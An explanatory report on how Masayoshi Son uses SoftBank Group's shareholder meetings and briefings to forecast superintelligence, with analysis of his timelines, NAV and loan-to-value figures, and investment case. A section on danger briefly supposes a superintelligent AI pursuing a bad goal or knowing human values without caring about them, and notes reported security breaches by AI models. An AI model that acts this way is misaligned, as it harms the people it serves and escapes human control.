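# SoftBank's shareholder meetings and results briefings as Masayoshi Son's platform for artificial superintelligence

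## How the meetings work and what SoftBank measures

SoftBank Group Corp. is an investment holding company in Tokyo, founded by Masayoshi Son, who still runs it as chairman and chief executive. Since 2023 he has used its annual general meeting (AGM), where shareholders vote each June, to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI at or above human level across most tasks) and artificial superintelligence (ASI, AI far beyond human intelligence). His finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, presents the accounts at a separate quarterly results briefing, where he also explains SoftBank's purchases as steps toward ASI.

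SoftBank makes or loses most of its money on shares in other companies. Kageyama (2026), in *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter*, describes it as an early investor in internet technology that now focuses on AI, telecommunications, robotics and e-commerce. Its largest holding is Arm, a British chip designer that it bought in 2016 and listed on Nasdaq in 2023. It had also invested $34.6 billion in OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, by March 2026, according to SoftBank Group's *Management Policy and Priority Issues to Address* (2026). Its technology investment funds, the Vision Funds, have stakes in hundreds of companies, and the second fund holds much of the OpenAI stake.

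SoftBank Corp. is the group's separately listed Japanese telecoms subsidiary, with its own president, Junichi Miyakawa, and its own AGM, held one day before the parent's (SoftBank Corp., 2026). People often confuse the two companies. AllMind's *Q1 2026 Softbank Corp Earnings Call*, for example, is a transcript of a briefing by the parent. One of Son's best-known lines about SoftBank Group, "We will rule the world in the end," comes from the subsidiary's shareholder meeting on 20 June 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Son Says Losing AI Bets Will Drive SoftBank to Win Big* (2023). The parent held its AGM the next morning.

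### The annual general meeting

The 2026 AGM took place at 10 a.m. on 24 June in a hall of the Tokyo International Forum. About 2,000 shareholders attended, according to Jiji Press' *Masayoshi Son Vows to Lead SoftBank Group for Another Decade* (2026). Son chairs these meetings under the company's articles of incorporation, which he cites at the start of GuruFocus' *SoftBank Group Corp Annual Shareholders Meeting Transcript* (2023). Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) AGM 2026 summary* (2026) lists the accounts, a strategy presentation, questions and votes, in that order. Shareholders can vote and ask questions online. SoftBank Group's *Questions and Opinions from Non-shareholders for 46th Annual General Meeting of Shareholders* (2026) also invited questions from the public, but promised no individual replies. The company streams the full meeting on its website, YouTube, LinkedIn and X, so Son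 addresses a much larger audience than the one in the hall.

In 2026, shareholders voted on a year-end dividend of ¥5.5 a share, an amendment to the articles of incorporation, and the election of nine directors. They do not vote on the strategy presentation. The closest available measure of their support for it is the vote on Son's own seat, which he won comfortably with 85.94%, according to SoftBank Group's *The 46th Annual General Meeting of Shareholders* (2026). Goto received 98.56%, and of the other eight directors only Kenneth Siegel, at 70.83%, received less support than Son. Shareholders can vote against a director over almost any grievance, so the votes against Son are weak evidence of opposition to superintelligence.

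SoftBank Group's *Live Webcasts* (2026) carries a disclaimer that classes all plans, forecasts and strategies in the broadcast as "forward-looking statements", from which actual results may differ materially. The company accepts no obligation to update or revise them, and says it has not verified what its speakers tell the audience about companies outside the group. Such wording is routine for listed companies and is no sign of bad faith. But it means that SoftBank need not revisit the subject if Son names a year for superintelligence and that year passes. Anyone who wants to score his forecasts has to compare the old speeches themselves.

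### The quarterly results briefing

SoftBank's fiscal year runs from April to March, and the company reports results every quarter. SoftBank Group's *Earnings Results for Q3 FY2025* (2026) lists the release of the accounts at 3:30 p.m. on 12 February 2026 and the start of Goto's webcast an hour later. A conference call for international investors followed the same day. Finance executives from the Vision Funds and Arm usually sit beside Goto to answer questions about their own businesses, and nobody votes at the briefings. The company then puts the video, slides, accounts and a data sheet online, under the same disclaimer as the AGM.

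The tone of the February call was very different from June. SoftBank Group's *Q3 FY2025 Global Conference Call Q&A* (2026) records fourteen questioners. Nine asked about funding, including loans, share issues and who would pay for data centres, and none of the fourteen asked when superintelligence would arrive.

Son had led these briefings himself for decades. Gearoid Reidy, in a column for the Taipei Times (2022), recalled slides of golden eggs and flying unicorns, and comparisons to Jesus Christ. Son handed the briefings over to Goto on 11 November 2022. SoftBank had announced that briefing in October, then issued an update, SoftBank Group's *(Update) Live Webcasts* (2022), stating that Goto would present the results and Son would give only opening remarks. Son spoke for about 25 minutes, nearly all of it about Arm, and left the rest to Goto. He wanted to devote the next few years to Arm's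 "next phase of explosive growth", according to UKTN's *Masayoshi Son to devote himself to ‘explosive growth’ of Arm* (2022). In February 2023 he did not attend the briefing, for the first time on record according to The Japan Times (2023).

In Bloomberg Línea's *SoftBank Loses $5.9 Billion In Q4 2022 as Son Skips Earnings Call*, Goto conceded that Son was certainly better at explaining the vision, but said a company does not need to set out its strategy every quarter. Reidy had already concluded that the June AGM would be investors' only chance to hear from Son. That was slightly too strong, since Son also appeared at the subsidiary's meeting, but the AGM became his main platform within the parent company's reporting year. He used to explain himself four times a year, including after bad quarters, and now does so mostly once a year.

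Goto still brought Son's vision into the briefings. At the June 2025 AGM, summarised in Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) AGM 2025 summary* (2026), Son set the goal of becoming the world's "No.1 ASI platform provider", by which he means a company that the superintelligence industry depends on. On the February 2026 call, an investor asked Goto how SoftBank ranked data centres, software and chips as investments. He replied that SoftBank had a larger aim, "to become a platform provider in the ASI era". He derived the priorities of robotics, semiconductors and data centres from that aim, and justified the purchase of DigitalBridge, an infrastructure investor, on the grounds that it would give SoftBank access to data-centre companies. By August 2026 he was opening with the idea. According to AllMind's rough transcript, he explained that SoftBank sets the target first and then "we always kind of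 think backwards" to what it should buy. In the quarterly briefings, Goto therefore reports on how SoftBank is paying to pursue Son's forecast, without testing the forecast itself.

### June 2023: from defence to offence

Son's return to the stage followed the worst stretch in the company's history. In August 2022 he had reported a quarterly loss of $23.4 billion. The Vision Fund accounted for $17.3 billion of it, as it marked down holdings such as the retailer Coupang and the delivery firm DoorDash, according to Bloomberg Línea's *SoftBank CEO Vows Sweeping Cost Cuts After Record $23.4 Billion Loss*. Son took the blame for buying start-ups at the top of the market. SoftBank went on the defensive, reducing its stake in the Chinese retailer Alibaba and almost stopping new investment. The Vision Fund spent $300 million in the three months to September 2022, 97% less than a year before.

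SoftBank still made a net loss of ¥970 billion in the year to March 2023. But its liquid assets, including an undrawn credit line, had risen from ¥2.9 trillion to ¥5.1 trillion, according to the Business Recorder. When Son faced shareholders on 21 June 2023, he had money again but very little to show for the last round of spending.

Son began by saying that the previous October he had felt his career amounted to too little, and had wept. "The tears didn't stop for days," he said, as quoted by Shin (2023) in *Billionaire VC Masayoshi Son says ChatGPT moves him to tears*. He then wanted to be an "architect" of humanity's future, and began inventing intensively. In *CEO Message*, his letter in that year's annual report, Son (2023) counted approximately 630 inventions in eight months, most of them related to superintelligent AI. He told the meeting that he would pitch an idea to ChatGPT and revise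 it in response to the chatbot's objections, repeating this several dozen times until ChatGPT called the idea feasible and wonderful.

The 630 are hard to assess. Son himself wrote that most would turn out to be duds, and a chatbot's approval after several dozen attempts is not much of a test. The number is better evidence of how absorbed Son was in the subject than of anything SoftBank could sell. The slide that drew the most attention calls for similar caution. It shows a curve of human progress that stays flat for millennia and then turns almost vertical at a point marked "Birth of Superhuman". SoftBank had labelled it "illustrative", and the bend was not based on data.

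Son's business message was that "the time has come to shift to offence mode." When one shareholder challenged him over recent performance and the lack of focus on AI, he said he regretted big mistakes. He defended the Vision Fund's record by arguing that one or two smash hits in a hundred would pay for all the failures, and that he had already found several. SoftBank's shares closed 3.7% higher.

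SoftBank's spending changed more gradually than the speech suggests. Goto had begun to soften the talk of defence a month earlier, and at the August briefing, in AllMind's *Q1 2024 SoftBank Group Corp Earnings Call*, he was still describing a careful and slow return to investing. The company's argument changed more sharply in June 2023, when Son moved from explaining SoftBank's losses to asking shareholders to judge it by a technology that did not exist yet.

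### Net asset value and loan-to-value

Profit is a poor guide to a company like this, because changes in the value of its holdings run through its accounts. SoftBank reported a record net profit of ¥5.0 trillion for the year to March 2026, and a loss of ¥1.1 trillion for the three months to September. Management prefers two other measures, which SoftBank Group's *Net Asset Value per Share* (2026) defines as follows:

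Net asset value (NAV) = value of shareholdings − net debt

Loan-to-value ratio (LTV) = net debt ÷ value of shareholdings

NAV is what would be left for shareholders, before tax, if SoftBank sold everything at the stated values and paid off its debt. LTV measures how much the portfolio relies on borrowing, and Goto's policy is to keep it below 25% in normal times.

Son (2026), in *CEO Message*, gave NAV as ¥74 trillion (about $458 billion) on 23 June 2026. Quartr's summary of the AGM the next day put debt at about 10–11% of assets. At the midpoint of 10.5%, NAV is 89.5% of the holdings, so the holdings are worth about ¥83 trillion (74 ÷ 0.895) and net debt is about ¥9 trillion. If the holdings lost half their value and the debt stayed the same, NAV would fall by more than half, to about ¥33 trillion, and LTV would double to about 21%.

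SoftBank's official figures for 30 June, only a week later, leave less room:

| | Holdings (¥tn) | Net debt (¥tn) | NAV (¥tn) | LTV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June 2026, from the AGM figures | 82.7 | 8.7 | 74.0 | 10.5% |
| The same, if holdings halve | 41.3 | 8.7 | 32.7 | 21.0% |
| 30 June 2026, official | 83.1 | 10.8 | 72.3 | 13.0% |
| The same, if holdings halve | 41.6 | 10.8 | 30.7 | 26.0% |

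On the official figures, a halving would push SoftBank past its 25% limit. The difference probably comes from how Son calculated his number. He started from NAV at the end of March and updated only the exchange rate and the share prices of four listed companies. SoftBank Group's *Fiscal 2025 in review* (2026) gives a March NAV of ¥40.1 trillion and an LTV of 17.0%, which imply net debt of about ¥8.2 trillion, close to what the AGM figures imply. In April, however, SoftBank borrowed to pay a $10 billion instalment on its OpenAI investment. Buying shares with borrowed money adds the same amount to holdings and to debt, so LTV rises but NAV doesn't change, and an audience that hears mainly about NAV will not notice the increase.

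Arm alone made up 60% of the holdings at the end of June, so one bad month for its shares can substantially reduce the total. By the August briefing, Goto's rough estimate of NAV had already fallen to ¥58.3 trillion.

NAV is also SoftBank's own estimate. SoftBank Group (2026) notes in the Japanese edition of its annual report that the figure is not based on audited numbers and that the company does not guarantee its accuracy. Both measures exclude asset-backed finance, mostly loans secured by shares SoftBank owns, which the company subtracts from both its holdings and its debt. On 30 June this financing came to about ¥4.7 trillion, secured by shares in Arm, SoftBank Corp. and the American operator T-Mobile. Adding it back to both sides leaves NAV unchanged but raises LTV from 13.0% to about 17.7%. SoftBank can therefore lower its reported LTV by borrowing against shares and using the cash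 to reduce its other debt, and Goto lists asset-backed financing among his ways of lowering the ratio.

### The gap between NAV and market value

SoftBank's shares trade at a discount to its NAV. On 23 June 2026 the company's market value was ¥37 trillion, half of the ¥74 trillion NAV that Son reported. He took this to mean that the share price does not yet fully reflect the value of the holdings. SoftBank Group's *Status of Implementation of Share Price-Conscious Management* (2026) attributes the discount to a strategy that outsiders find complex, the large share of holdings in unlisted companies such as OpenAI, and the difficulty of judging how far AI businesses will grow.

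Those reasons are plausible, but a sceptical investor could accept all of them and still think the lower price is correct. NAV ignores the tax that SoftBank might owe on a sale, and an unlisted company's value is an estimate until somebody buys the shares. SoftBank's shareholders also don't own the portfolio directly, so their returns depend on what Son decides to do with it next. After the Vision Fund's losses, it is reasonable to discount the stock for that risk.

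The discount cannot be a judgement on superintelligence in particular, because it was already 39% in March 2021 and 50% in March 2022, before Son had given any of these speeches. In March 2026, after three years of them, it was 49%.

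## What Son has forecast about AGI and superintelligence

Son was predicting machines smarter than people long before ChatGPT. In February 2017 he told a telecoms conference in Barcelona that computers would overtake human intelligence within 30 years, and joked that "we will be less than our shoes", as Fortune reported at the time. From 2023 he made forecasts much more often and sometimes revised them within months. The table lists the main ones, with phrases such as "within ten years" converted into calendar years.

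| Occasion | Claim | Deadline | What AI is compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017, Barcelona | AI passes human intelligence, with an IQ 1,000 times the average | About 2047 | The average person |
| July 2023, annual report | Singularity | 2033 | All humans together |
| July 2023, annual report | Superintelligence, at least 10,000 times | "A few decades" | The sum of human intelligence |
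| October 2023, SoftBank World | AGI, 10 times | 2033, or 2030 in some reports | The sum of human intelligence |
| October 2023, SoftBank World | ASI, 10,000 times | 2043 | "Human intelligence" (one person or everyone is unclear) |
| June 2024, AGM | AGI, 1 to 10 times | 2027–2029 | The smartest humans |
| June 2024, AGM | ASI, 10,000 times | About 2034 | Human intelligence |
| Early October 2024, SoftBank event | AGI | 2026–2027 | Human level |
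| Late October 2024, Riyadh | ASI, 10,000 times | 2035 | One human brain |
| February 2025, Tokyo | AGI | "Much sooner" than February 2027 | Not stated |
| June 2026, CNBC interview | Superintelligence | Mid-2028 | "All of us", with no multiple |
| June 2026, CNBC interview | AI ahead in 70–80% of subjects | Within a few years | Humans, subject by subject |
| October 2026, Kyoto | AI starts helping robots act in the physical world | From 2027 | No comparison |

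### A nearer deadline and a lower bar

Son's July 2023 forecasts come from *Going on the Offensive to Lead the Information Revolution* (2023), the letter in which he counted his inventions. He defined the singularity there as AI surpassing "the collective intelligence of humans". In October, at SoftBank World, the telecoms subsidiary's customer conference, he used the term AGI for something ten times as intelligent as all of humanity. Reuters called this his first timeline for AGI and reported it as ten years. Fortune's *Softbank’s CEO says you’ll end up like a mindless goldfish* (2023) and Maruccia's *SoftBank CEO says artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be here* gave 2030 instead.

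Son's speech was as much a sales pitch as a forecast. He asked the audience whether they wanted to be goldfish and called people who deny AI's potential hallucinators. He also said he thought he was the only person who believed AGI would come within a decade, but Fortune's article quoted Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, who had said in May that developers were "very close" to machines smarter than people.

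By June 2024, eight months later, Son had moved his forecast for AGI up to between 2027 and 2029, but he was now comparing AGI with the smartest individual humans instead of all humanity. If intelligence could be added up, AI ten times as intelligent as all eight billion people would equal 80 billion people, and AI ten times as intelligent as one person would equal ten. The superintelligence he described in June 2024, equal to 10,000 people, would then be one eight-millionth as intelligent as the AGI he described in October 2023.

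Those sums can't be taken literally, because eight billion people don't think as one mind, and Son may have been speaking loosely. The change still matters, because a shareholder who noticed only that AGI had moved from ten years away to three to five would conclude that Son had seen faster progress, and would miss that he had also made the target much easier to reach.

Son's forecast dates varied even within a single AGM. In the written version of his June 2024 speech, *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity* (Son, 2024), he predicted AGI "in less than ten years" and ASI in about ten. AI News reported his spoken forecasts as 2030 for AGI and 2035 for ASI. By early October, he had shortened his AGI forecast to two or three years (Hemmadi, 2024, *SoftBank’s Masayoshi Son says human-level AI is a few years away*). Later that month, he told an audience in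 Riyadh that ASI would exist by 2035 (Bridge, *SoftBank's Son says artificial super intelligence to exist by 2035*).

In February 2025 Son shortened his AGI forecast again. Axios' *OpenAI and SoftBank partner to push AGI and agents* (2025) reports that he expected AGI much sooner than in two years, and Business Today (2025) gives his forecast as "much earlier" than the two to three years he had previously predicted. At the AGM that June he still described ASI as exceeding human capabilities by 10,000 times. The ten-year deadline in Free Malaysia Today's *SoftBank aims to become top ‘artificial super intelligence’ platform provider* (2025) applies to SoftBank's position in the industry, not to the arrival of ASI.

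In a CNBC interview in June 2026, Son said superintelligence was coming "in the next two years". According to Quartz (2026), he said his 2024 forecast of ten years was deliberately cautious and that he had privately expected four. He held back because people would have been shocked, according to the Chinese report *超级智能”两年内到来？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Both the private forecast and the new one point to mid-2028, so if his account is right, his real forecast did not change, and the one he gave shareholders was six years later than what he believed. His private forecast from 2024 cannot be verified now, and having two forecasts lets him be right if either comes true.

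Three weeks after the interview, Son was vaguer with shareholders. Constellation Research's *The world according to Softbank CEO Masayoshi Son* quotes him telling the 2026 AGM that "ASI will be coming", and that he would pursue it in his seventies, which run from 2027 to 2037. In the accompanying letter, *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider* (2026), Son wrote that he could work for another 10 or 15 years, but did not say which year he expected ASI.

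### The June 2024 speech

Son made his fullest case for superintelligence in his speech at the AGM on 21 June 2024. According to the translated transcript in Wallstreetcn's *Masayoshi Son SoftBank Shareholders Meeting Latest Speech* (2024), he began by telling shareholders that he had hardly slept. He said he had been thinking for a year about how to achieve ASI and had solved the hardest part at four that morning. He had then started phoning the United States to check his solution, which he did not share in the speech.

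Son said he had settled on ASI as SoftBank's goal on 11 June 2023 but kept it to himself because he was unsure the company could do it, and that he was now certain. *SoftBank’s billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth* (Daniel, 2024) quotes him as calling everything SoftBank had done so far a "warm up" and saying "I was born to realize ASI". Most of the speech linked this mission to things SoftBank already owned, with videos of a Boston Dynamics robot and of a self-driving car that needs no detailed map.

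He also told shareholders that share prices, buybacks and dividends were trivial by comparison, and that the ¥20 trillion rise in NAV over the past year was a margin of error. The timing was convenient because earlier that month, according to Bridge and Uranaka's *SoftBank CEO talks up artificial super intelligence ambitions*, a source had told Reuters that the activist investor Elliott Management held more than $2 billion of SoftBank shares and wanted a $15 billion buyback. Son said SoftBank was always ready to buy back shares but had no plans to.

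Near the end, Son asked why anyone should want a machine 10,000 times more intelligent than people. His father had died of cancer the year before, and he had wept every day. His mother had suffered a stroke. Human-level intelligence had not prevented either, and he argued that AGI would not be enough because it "simply substitutes human intelligence", as his written version puts it. He said ASI might cure such diseases, stop an asteroid, prevent traffic deaths, and protect people from earthquakes and pandemics.

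There is no reason to doubt the grief, but the argument has a gap. If AGI matched the best human scientists, its owners could run a million copies day and night, and nobody has tried that on cancer. Clinical trials also take years because researchers have to wait to see what happens to patients, and a smarter machine could design better trials without removing all of the waiting. The asteroid is a poor example too, because human intelligence was enough for NASA to change an asteroid's orbit in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it.

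### What "10,000 times smarter" could mean

IQ doesn't work as a scale for Son's forecasts because IQ tests rank people against each other, with the average set at 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 130 means that someone did better than about 98% of people, not that they are 30% smarter. The highest score expected among eight billion people is about 195. Son's 2017 forecast of an IQ 1,000 times the average would mean a score of 100,000, or 6,660 standard deviations above the mean, which no test could produce.

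Ratios make sense for speed, memory, cost or the amount of work done, but the answer depends entirely on which ability one picks. A pocket calculator passed 10,000 times human speed at arithmetic decades ago. Son came closest to something measurable when he wrote in 2024 that ASI could cut traffic accidents "to a ten-thousandth of today's level". That is a hope about one application, however, and he seems to have taken the number from the slogan.

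Son gave no calculation for the 10,000 figure in that letter either, writing that expert opinions may vary and that 10,000 was "my view". In the speech he gave a range of 100 to 10,000 times. The figure's precision is hard to credit because it stayed at 10,000 when he changed the comparison from all of humanity to a single brain, and again when he moved the deadline by years. A calculated figure would have changed with its inputs, so "10,000 times" is better read as "vastly".

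### How AGI is supposed to become ASI

In his 2024 letter, Son described ASI as the "culmination of a network of AGI models stimulating each other", each speeding up the others' development. According to Quartz, he told the AGM that ASI models would in turn work together like neurons in a human brain.

By 2026 Son's forecast had become more concrete. After talking to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and engineers at the company, he told CNBC that "a model is designing" a future OpenAI model. Once models are better at this than engineers, each one builds a smarter successor that is even better at building the next. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

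This is the strongest part of Son's case, because some of it is already happening. OpenAI would not discuss unreleased models with Quartz, but pointed to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026 whose early versions helped debug its own training. OpenAI's rival Anthropic reported in mid-2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. By September the share was over 90%, according to *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026). Anthropic also said in mid-2026 that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, though this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

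Whether self-improvement keeps accelerating depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one, which may be harder to achieve. It also depends on the supply of chips and electricity for new models. Son wrote in 2024 that power shortages could prove "the biggest bottleneck". Even if a model can write its successor's code overnight, building the power stations that new models need takes much longer.

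### What Son says about danger

Son has talked about the dangers of AI since at least 2017, usually briefly and in terms of misuse. In Barcelona he said AI would be a partner if people used it right and a risk if they misused it. In his 2023 letter he wrote that abuse of unconstrained AI could have "devastating consequences" and that the world needed to discuss rules, but warned against over-regulation. He thought giving AI the ability to reason would help ensure it was used safely and peacefully. In his 2024 letter he raised questions about work and happiness in a world with ASI, but the only risk management he promised concerned SoftBank's debt.

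In his June 2025 letter for SoftBank Group's annual report, Son wrote that an AI more capable than people, but without empathy or care, could pose significant risks. He dismissed the worry: "I do not, however, believe AI is that foolish." He argued that because humanity had created and nurtured AI, it should live alongside people as a partner.

Calling it "foolish" to harm people assumes that doing so would be a mistake, which a clever enough machine would avoid. But intelligence helps an agent achieve its aims, whatever they are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues, in what he calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A superintelligent machine with a bad goal would not be foolish to pursue it, and would be very good at doing so. The same objection applies to Son's hope from 2023 that reasoning would make AI safe.

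His point about nurture deserves more credit, since developers train models on human writing, which teaches them a lot about human morality. But a model could know what people value without caring about it, as a con artist does. An argument Son made in October 2023 also counts against him. He said it was wrong to think AI could not be smarter than humans just because humans created it. If AI can surpass its creators in intelligence, it is unclear why having human creators would guarantee that it is kind.

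In 2026, Son wrote that people should understand ASI as superintelligence "guided by wisdom", in harmony with human reason and morality. The goal is hard to fault, but the definition offers little reassurance, because a system with the intelligence but not the wisdom would be just as dangerous whatever it was called. The definition also makes his forecast harder to assess, since ASI must now be wise as well as intelligent.

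Son sounded more worried in Kyoto on 4 October 2026, when he said superintelligence in the wrong hands could become "super dangerous" and that countries had to build trust to control it. Bloomberg called the remark uncharacteristic and linked it to recent security breaches by AI models, according to *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands* (Constantin, 2026). The danger he described was still misuse by people. At the same event, he kept to his optimistic timetable, saying AI would begin helping robots act in the physical world in 2027 (卜, *一向力挺AI的孙正义突然警告：超级智能可能“极其危险*).

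### The AGI forecasts against AI in late 2026

No ASI deadline has passed yet, but the AGI forecasts are close enough to check. One useful test is the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) reported a score of 2.5% for the best agent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

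That is very rapid progress, but AI still falls short of professional standard on more than half of the projects. In mathematics, however, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. AI has arguably met the June 2024 standard of "the smartest humans" in mathematics, but it has some way to go in ordinary freelance work.

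Son's June 2024 window of 2027 to 2029 looked aggressive when he announced it but now looks quite reasonable. His February 2025 forecast looks worse. "Much sooner" than two years should mean well before February 2027, and AI that fails most freelance projects is not at human level across most tasks. Son seems to agree. In the June 2026 interview, he expected AI to beat humans in 70–80% of subjects within the next few years, according to IT之家's *软银孙正义：OpenAI正用AI设计AI模型，ASI未来2年到来* (2026), so he cannot have thought it was at that level already. That expectation is also hard to reconcile with superintelligence by 2028, unless ASI can still be worse than people in a fifth or more of all subjects.

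Reuters judged that Son's older predictions about the mobile internet had largely come true, but that those about the "internet of things", or connected everyday devices, had not.

### Cristal intelligence and the billion agents

Son has also made promises with much shorter deadlines about SoftBank's own use of AI. On 3 February 2025 he and Altman announced Cristal intelligence, a system of AI agents that would connect to all of a company's data and software. SoftBank Corp. planned to use it to automate more than 100 million of its own workflows (SoftBank, 2025), and a joint venture with OpenAI would sell it to large Japanese companies. Son compared firms with and without such agents to countries with and without electricity. Less than a year earlier he had written that even AGI would bring "no dramatic changes in our way of life".

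Son wrote in his June 2025 letter that SoftBank was deploying Cristal intelligence across 2,500 business systems, including payroll and sales, and aimed to launch "one of the world's largest AI agents" across the company by the end of 2025. Other Japanese companies would get it after SoftBank had tested it.

Three weeks later, Son promised a billion AI agents by the end of the year, according to heise online's *Softbank* and Tech Edition's *SoftBank plans a billion AI agents to boost workers like ‘thousand-armed deities’*. Tech Edition dates the speech to 17 July, but SoftBank Group's *A Special Session with Masayoshi Son and Sam Altman at SoftBank World* (2025) gives the date as 16 July. Son estimated that replacing one employee would take about 1,000 agents. At that rate, a billion agents could replace a million people, far more than the SoftBank group employs.

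Both deadlines passed at the end of 2025, and it is unclear whether SoftBank met either. According to SoftBank Corp, the joint venture supplies the OpenAI technology used in "Patching as a Service", a defence against cyberattacks that Son presented to about 200 clients in June 2026. But in his letter to shareholders that month, Son mentions neither Cristal intelligence nor the company-wide agent, and gives no count of agents. This doesn't prove SoftBank missed the targets, but he would probably have mentioned a billion working agents if the company had them.

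## From forecast to investment: the argument and the money

Son uses his forecasts to justify what SoftBank buys. He argues that ASI is coming, that it will take a large share of world output, that a few companies will earn most of the profit, and that SoftBank can be one of those companies if it owns the parts the industry needs. The investments pay off as he expects only if all four claims hold. If each claim had an independent 70% chance of being right, the chance of all four being right would be about 24%.

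In the letter accompanying the June 2025 AGM, SoftBank Group's *Message from Our CEO* (2025), Son predicted that within ten years a small number of ASI leaders would generate value equal to at least 5% of world GDP, or about ¥1,300 trillion, at profit margins approaching 50%. He expected such high margins because platform companies like Google and Microsoft become more profitable as they grow, in contrast to most of Japanese industry, whose margins had shrunk over 30 years. He called Arm and OpenAI the "two essential engines" of the plan and wrote that he was "staking everything on the world of ASI".

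A year later, in his June 2026 letter, Son's two engines had become four areas: AI models, semiconductors, infrastructure and robots. He compared them to the corners of the board in Othello, a game in which players flip each other's discs. A disc in a corner can't be flipped, so a player who takes all four corners can win from far behind. SoftBank's corners are OpenAI, Arm, planned data centres in Ohio (10 gigawatts) and France (5 gigawatts), and the robotics business it has agreed to buy from the Swiss engineering company ABB.

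The comparison with corners in Othello overstates the strength of SoftBank's position, because corners are valuable for their permanence and very little in the AI industry has been permanent so far. SoftBank controls Arm, but it owns only about 13% of OpenAI, and a rival can overtake OpenAI at any time. When Son wrote the letter, the two data centres were still plans and the ABB purchase had not closed.

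Son's claim about world output is easier to accept, and it barely depends on superintelligence. A machine 10,000 times more intelligent than a person ought to take over far more than 5% of the economy, but AI that is merely very useful could conceivably take over 5%. SoftBank could therefore make a lot of money even if ASI never arrives.

The claim about profit is weaker. It has one very good precedent in Nvidia, the American AI chipmaker, which kept about 56% of its sales as net profit in the year to January 2025. But useful inventions usually benefit their users more than their makers. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2% of the value their innovations created. If several companies sell similar AI models, competition will push prices down, and most of the gains will go to customers.

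### Two years or twenty-five

Son had already used the 5% figure in Riyadh in October 2024. According to the interview transcript in Wallstreetcn's *Super AI will be 10,000 times smarter than the human brain* (2024), he said ASI would need 400 gigawatts of data-centre power, 200 million chips and $9 trillion in total investment. He exaggerated slightly when he said 400 gigawatts was more than the total power of the United States, where demand averages about 460 gigawatts.

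One Reuters report gave the $9 trillion as $900 trillion, about eight times the world's annual economic output, and the headline on Wallstreetcn's own article gives it as $900 billion. Dividing by the number of chips shows that $9 trillion is the right figure. Each chip and its share of the buildings and power would then cost $45,000, which is plausible, compared with $4.5 million at $900 trillion and $4,500 at $900 billion.

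Son weighed this investment against a projected profit of about $4 trillion a year, enough to earn back $9 trillion in just over two years. "$9 trillion is not too large, maybe too small," he said. The profit figure follows from the assumptions he later gave shareholders. Sales of ¥1,300 trillion were about $9 trillion at the exchange rate in his 2025 letter, and a margin a little under 50% gives a profit of about $4 trillion. If those sales are 5% of world GDP, world GDP is $180 trillion, compared with about $110 trillion in 2024. The table keeps world GDP at $180 trillion and changes only AI's share and the margin.

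| AI companies' share of world GDP | Profit margin | Yearly profit | Time to earn back $9 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 45% | About $4 trillion | Just over 2 years |
| 5% | 20% | $1.8 trillion | 5 years |
| 1% | 45% | $0.8 trillion | 11 years |
| 1% | 20% | $0.36 trillion | 25 years |

Son presented 5% as the view of the "most negative critics", but a pessimist could easily pick 1%. At 1% and 20%, the payback time would be 25 years, but AI chips last perhaps five years before they wear out or newer ones make them uneconomic. The owners would have to replace the chips several times before they had paid for the first set, so the investment would probably never pay off.

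Son's cost estimate may also be too low. OpenAI's plan for Stargate was $500 billion for 10 gigawatts, or $50 billion per gigawatt, more than twice what Son's figures imply. At that price, 400 gigawatts would cost $20 trillion, which would take five years to earn back even at $4 trillion a year. That would still be an excellent investment if the $4 trillion materialises, so the case depends mostly on the share and the margin, the two numbers for which Son has offered the least evidence.

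At SoftBank World in July 2026, Son raised his figures again, to $5 trillion a year and an AI share of 20% of GDP by 2040. The two figures can't both describe sales, since 20% of the world economy is already more than $20 trillion. The $5 trillion makes most sense as yearly investment. Critics complained that Son did not show how he reached the figures. The complaint is fair because, at an unchanged margin, quadrupling AI's share of GDP also quadruples the profit that is supposed to justify the spending.

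### ¥1 quadrillion by 2042

At the June 2026 AGM, Son turned the argument into a target for SoftBank. He wants its net asset value to grow from ¥74 trillion to ¥1 quadrillion (¥1,000 trillion, or about $6.2 trillion) by 2042. He described SoftBank as a goose and each trillion yen as a golden egg.

The target is less extreme than it sounds, because it seems to require slower growth than SoftBank has already achieved. Net asset value would have to multiply by 13.5 in 16 years, which is growth of about 17.7% a year. In the 16 years from 2010, it grew from ¥3 trillion to ¥74 trillion, or about 22% a year.

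That comparison depends heavily on the day he chose. NAV was ¥40.1 trillion at the end of March, before Arm's share price soared. By 5 August, NAV had fallen back to ¥58.3 trillion, according to SoftBank Group's *Q1 FY2026 Earnings Results* (2026). The next table repeats Son's calculation with each figure, counting 16 years in both directions.

| Starting NAV | Past growth, from ¥3 trillion in 2010 | Growth needed for ¥1 quadrillion in 2042 |
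|---|---|---|
| ¥40.1 trillion (31 March 2026) | 17.6% a year | 22.3% a year |
| ¥74 trillion (23 June 2026) | 22.2% a year | 17.7% a year |
| ¥58.3 trillion (5 August 2026) | 20.4% a year | 19.4% a year |

With the March figure, SoftBank would have to grow considerably faster than it had before, rather than more slowly. That makes the target very ambitious instead of cautious, and the difference comes from three months of trading in one share.

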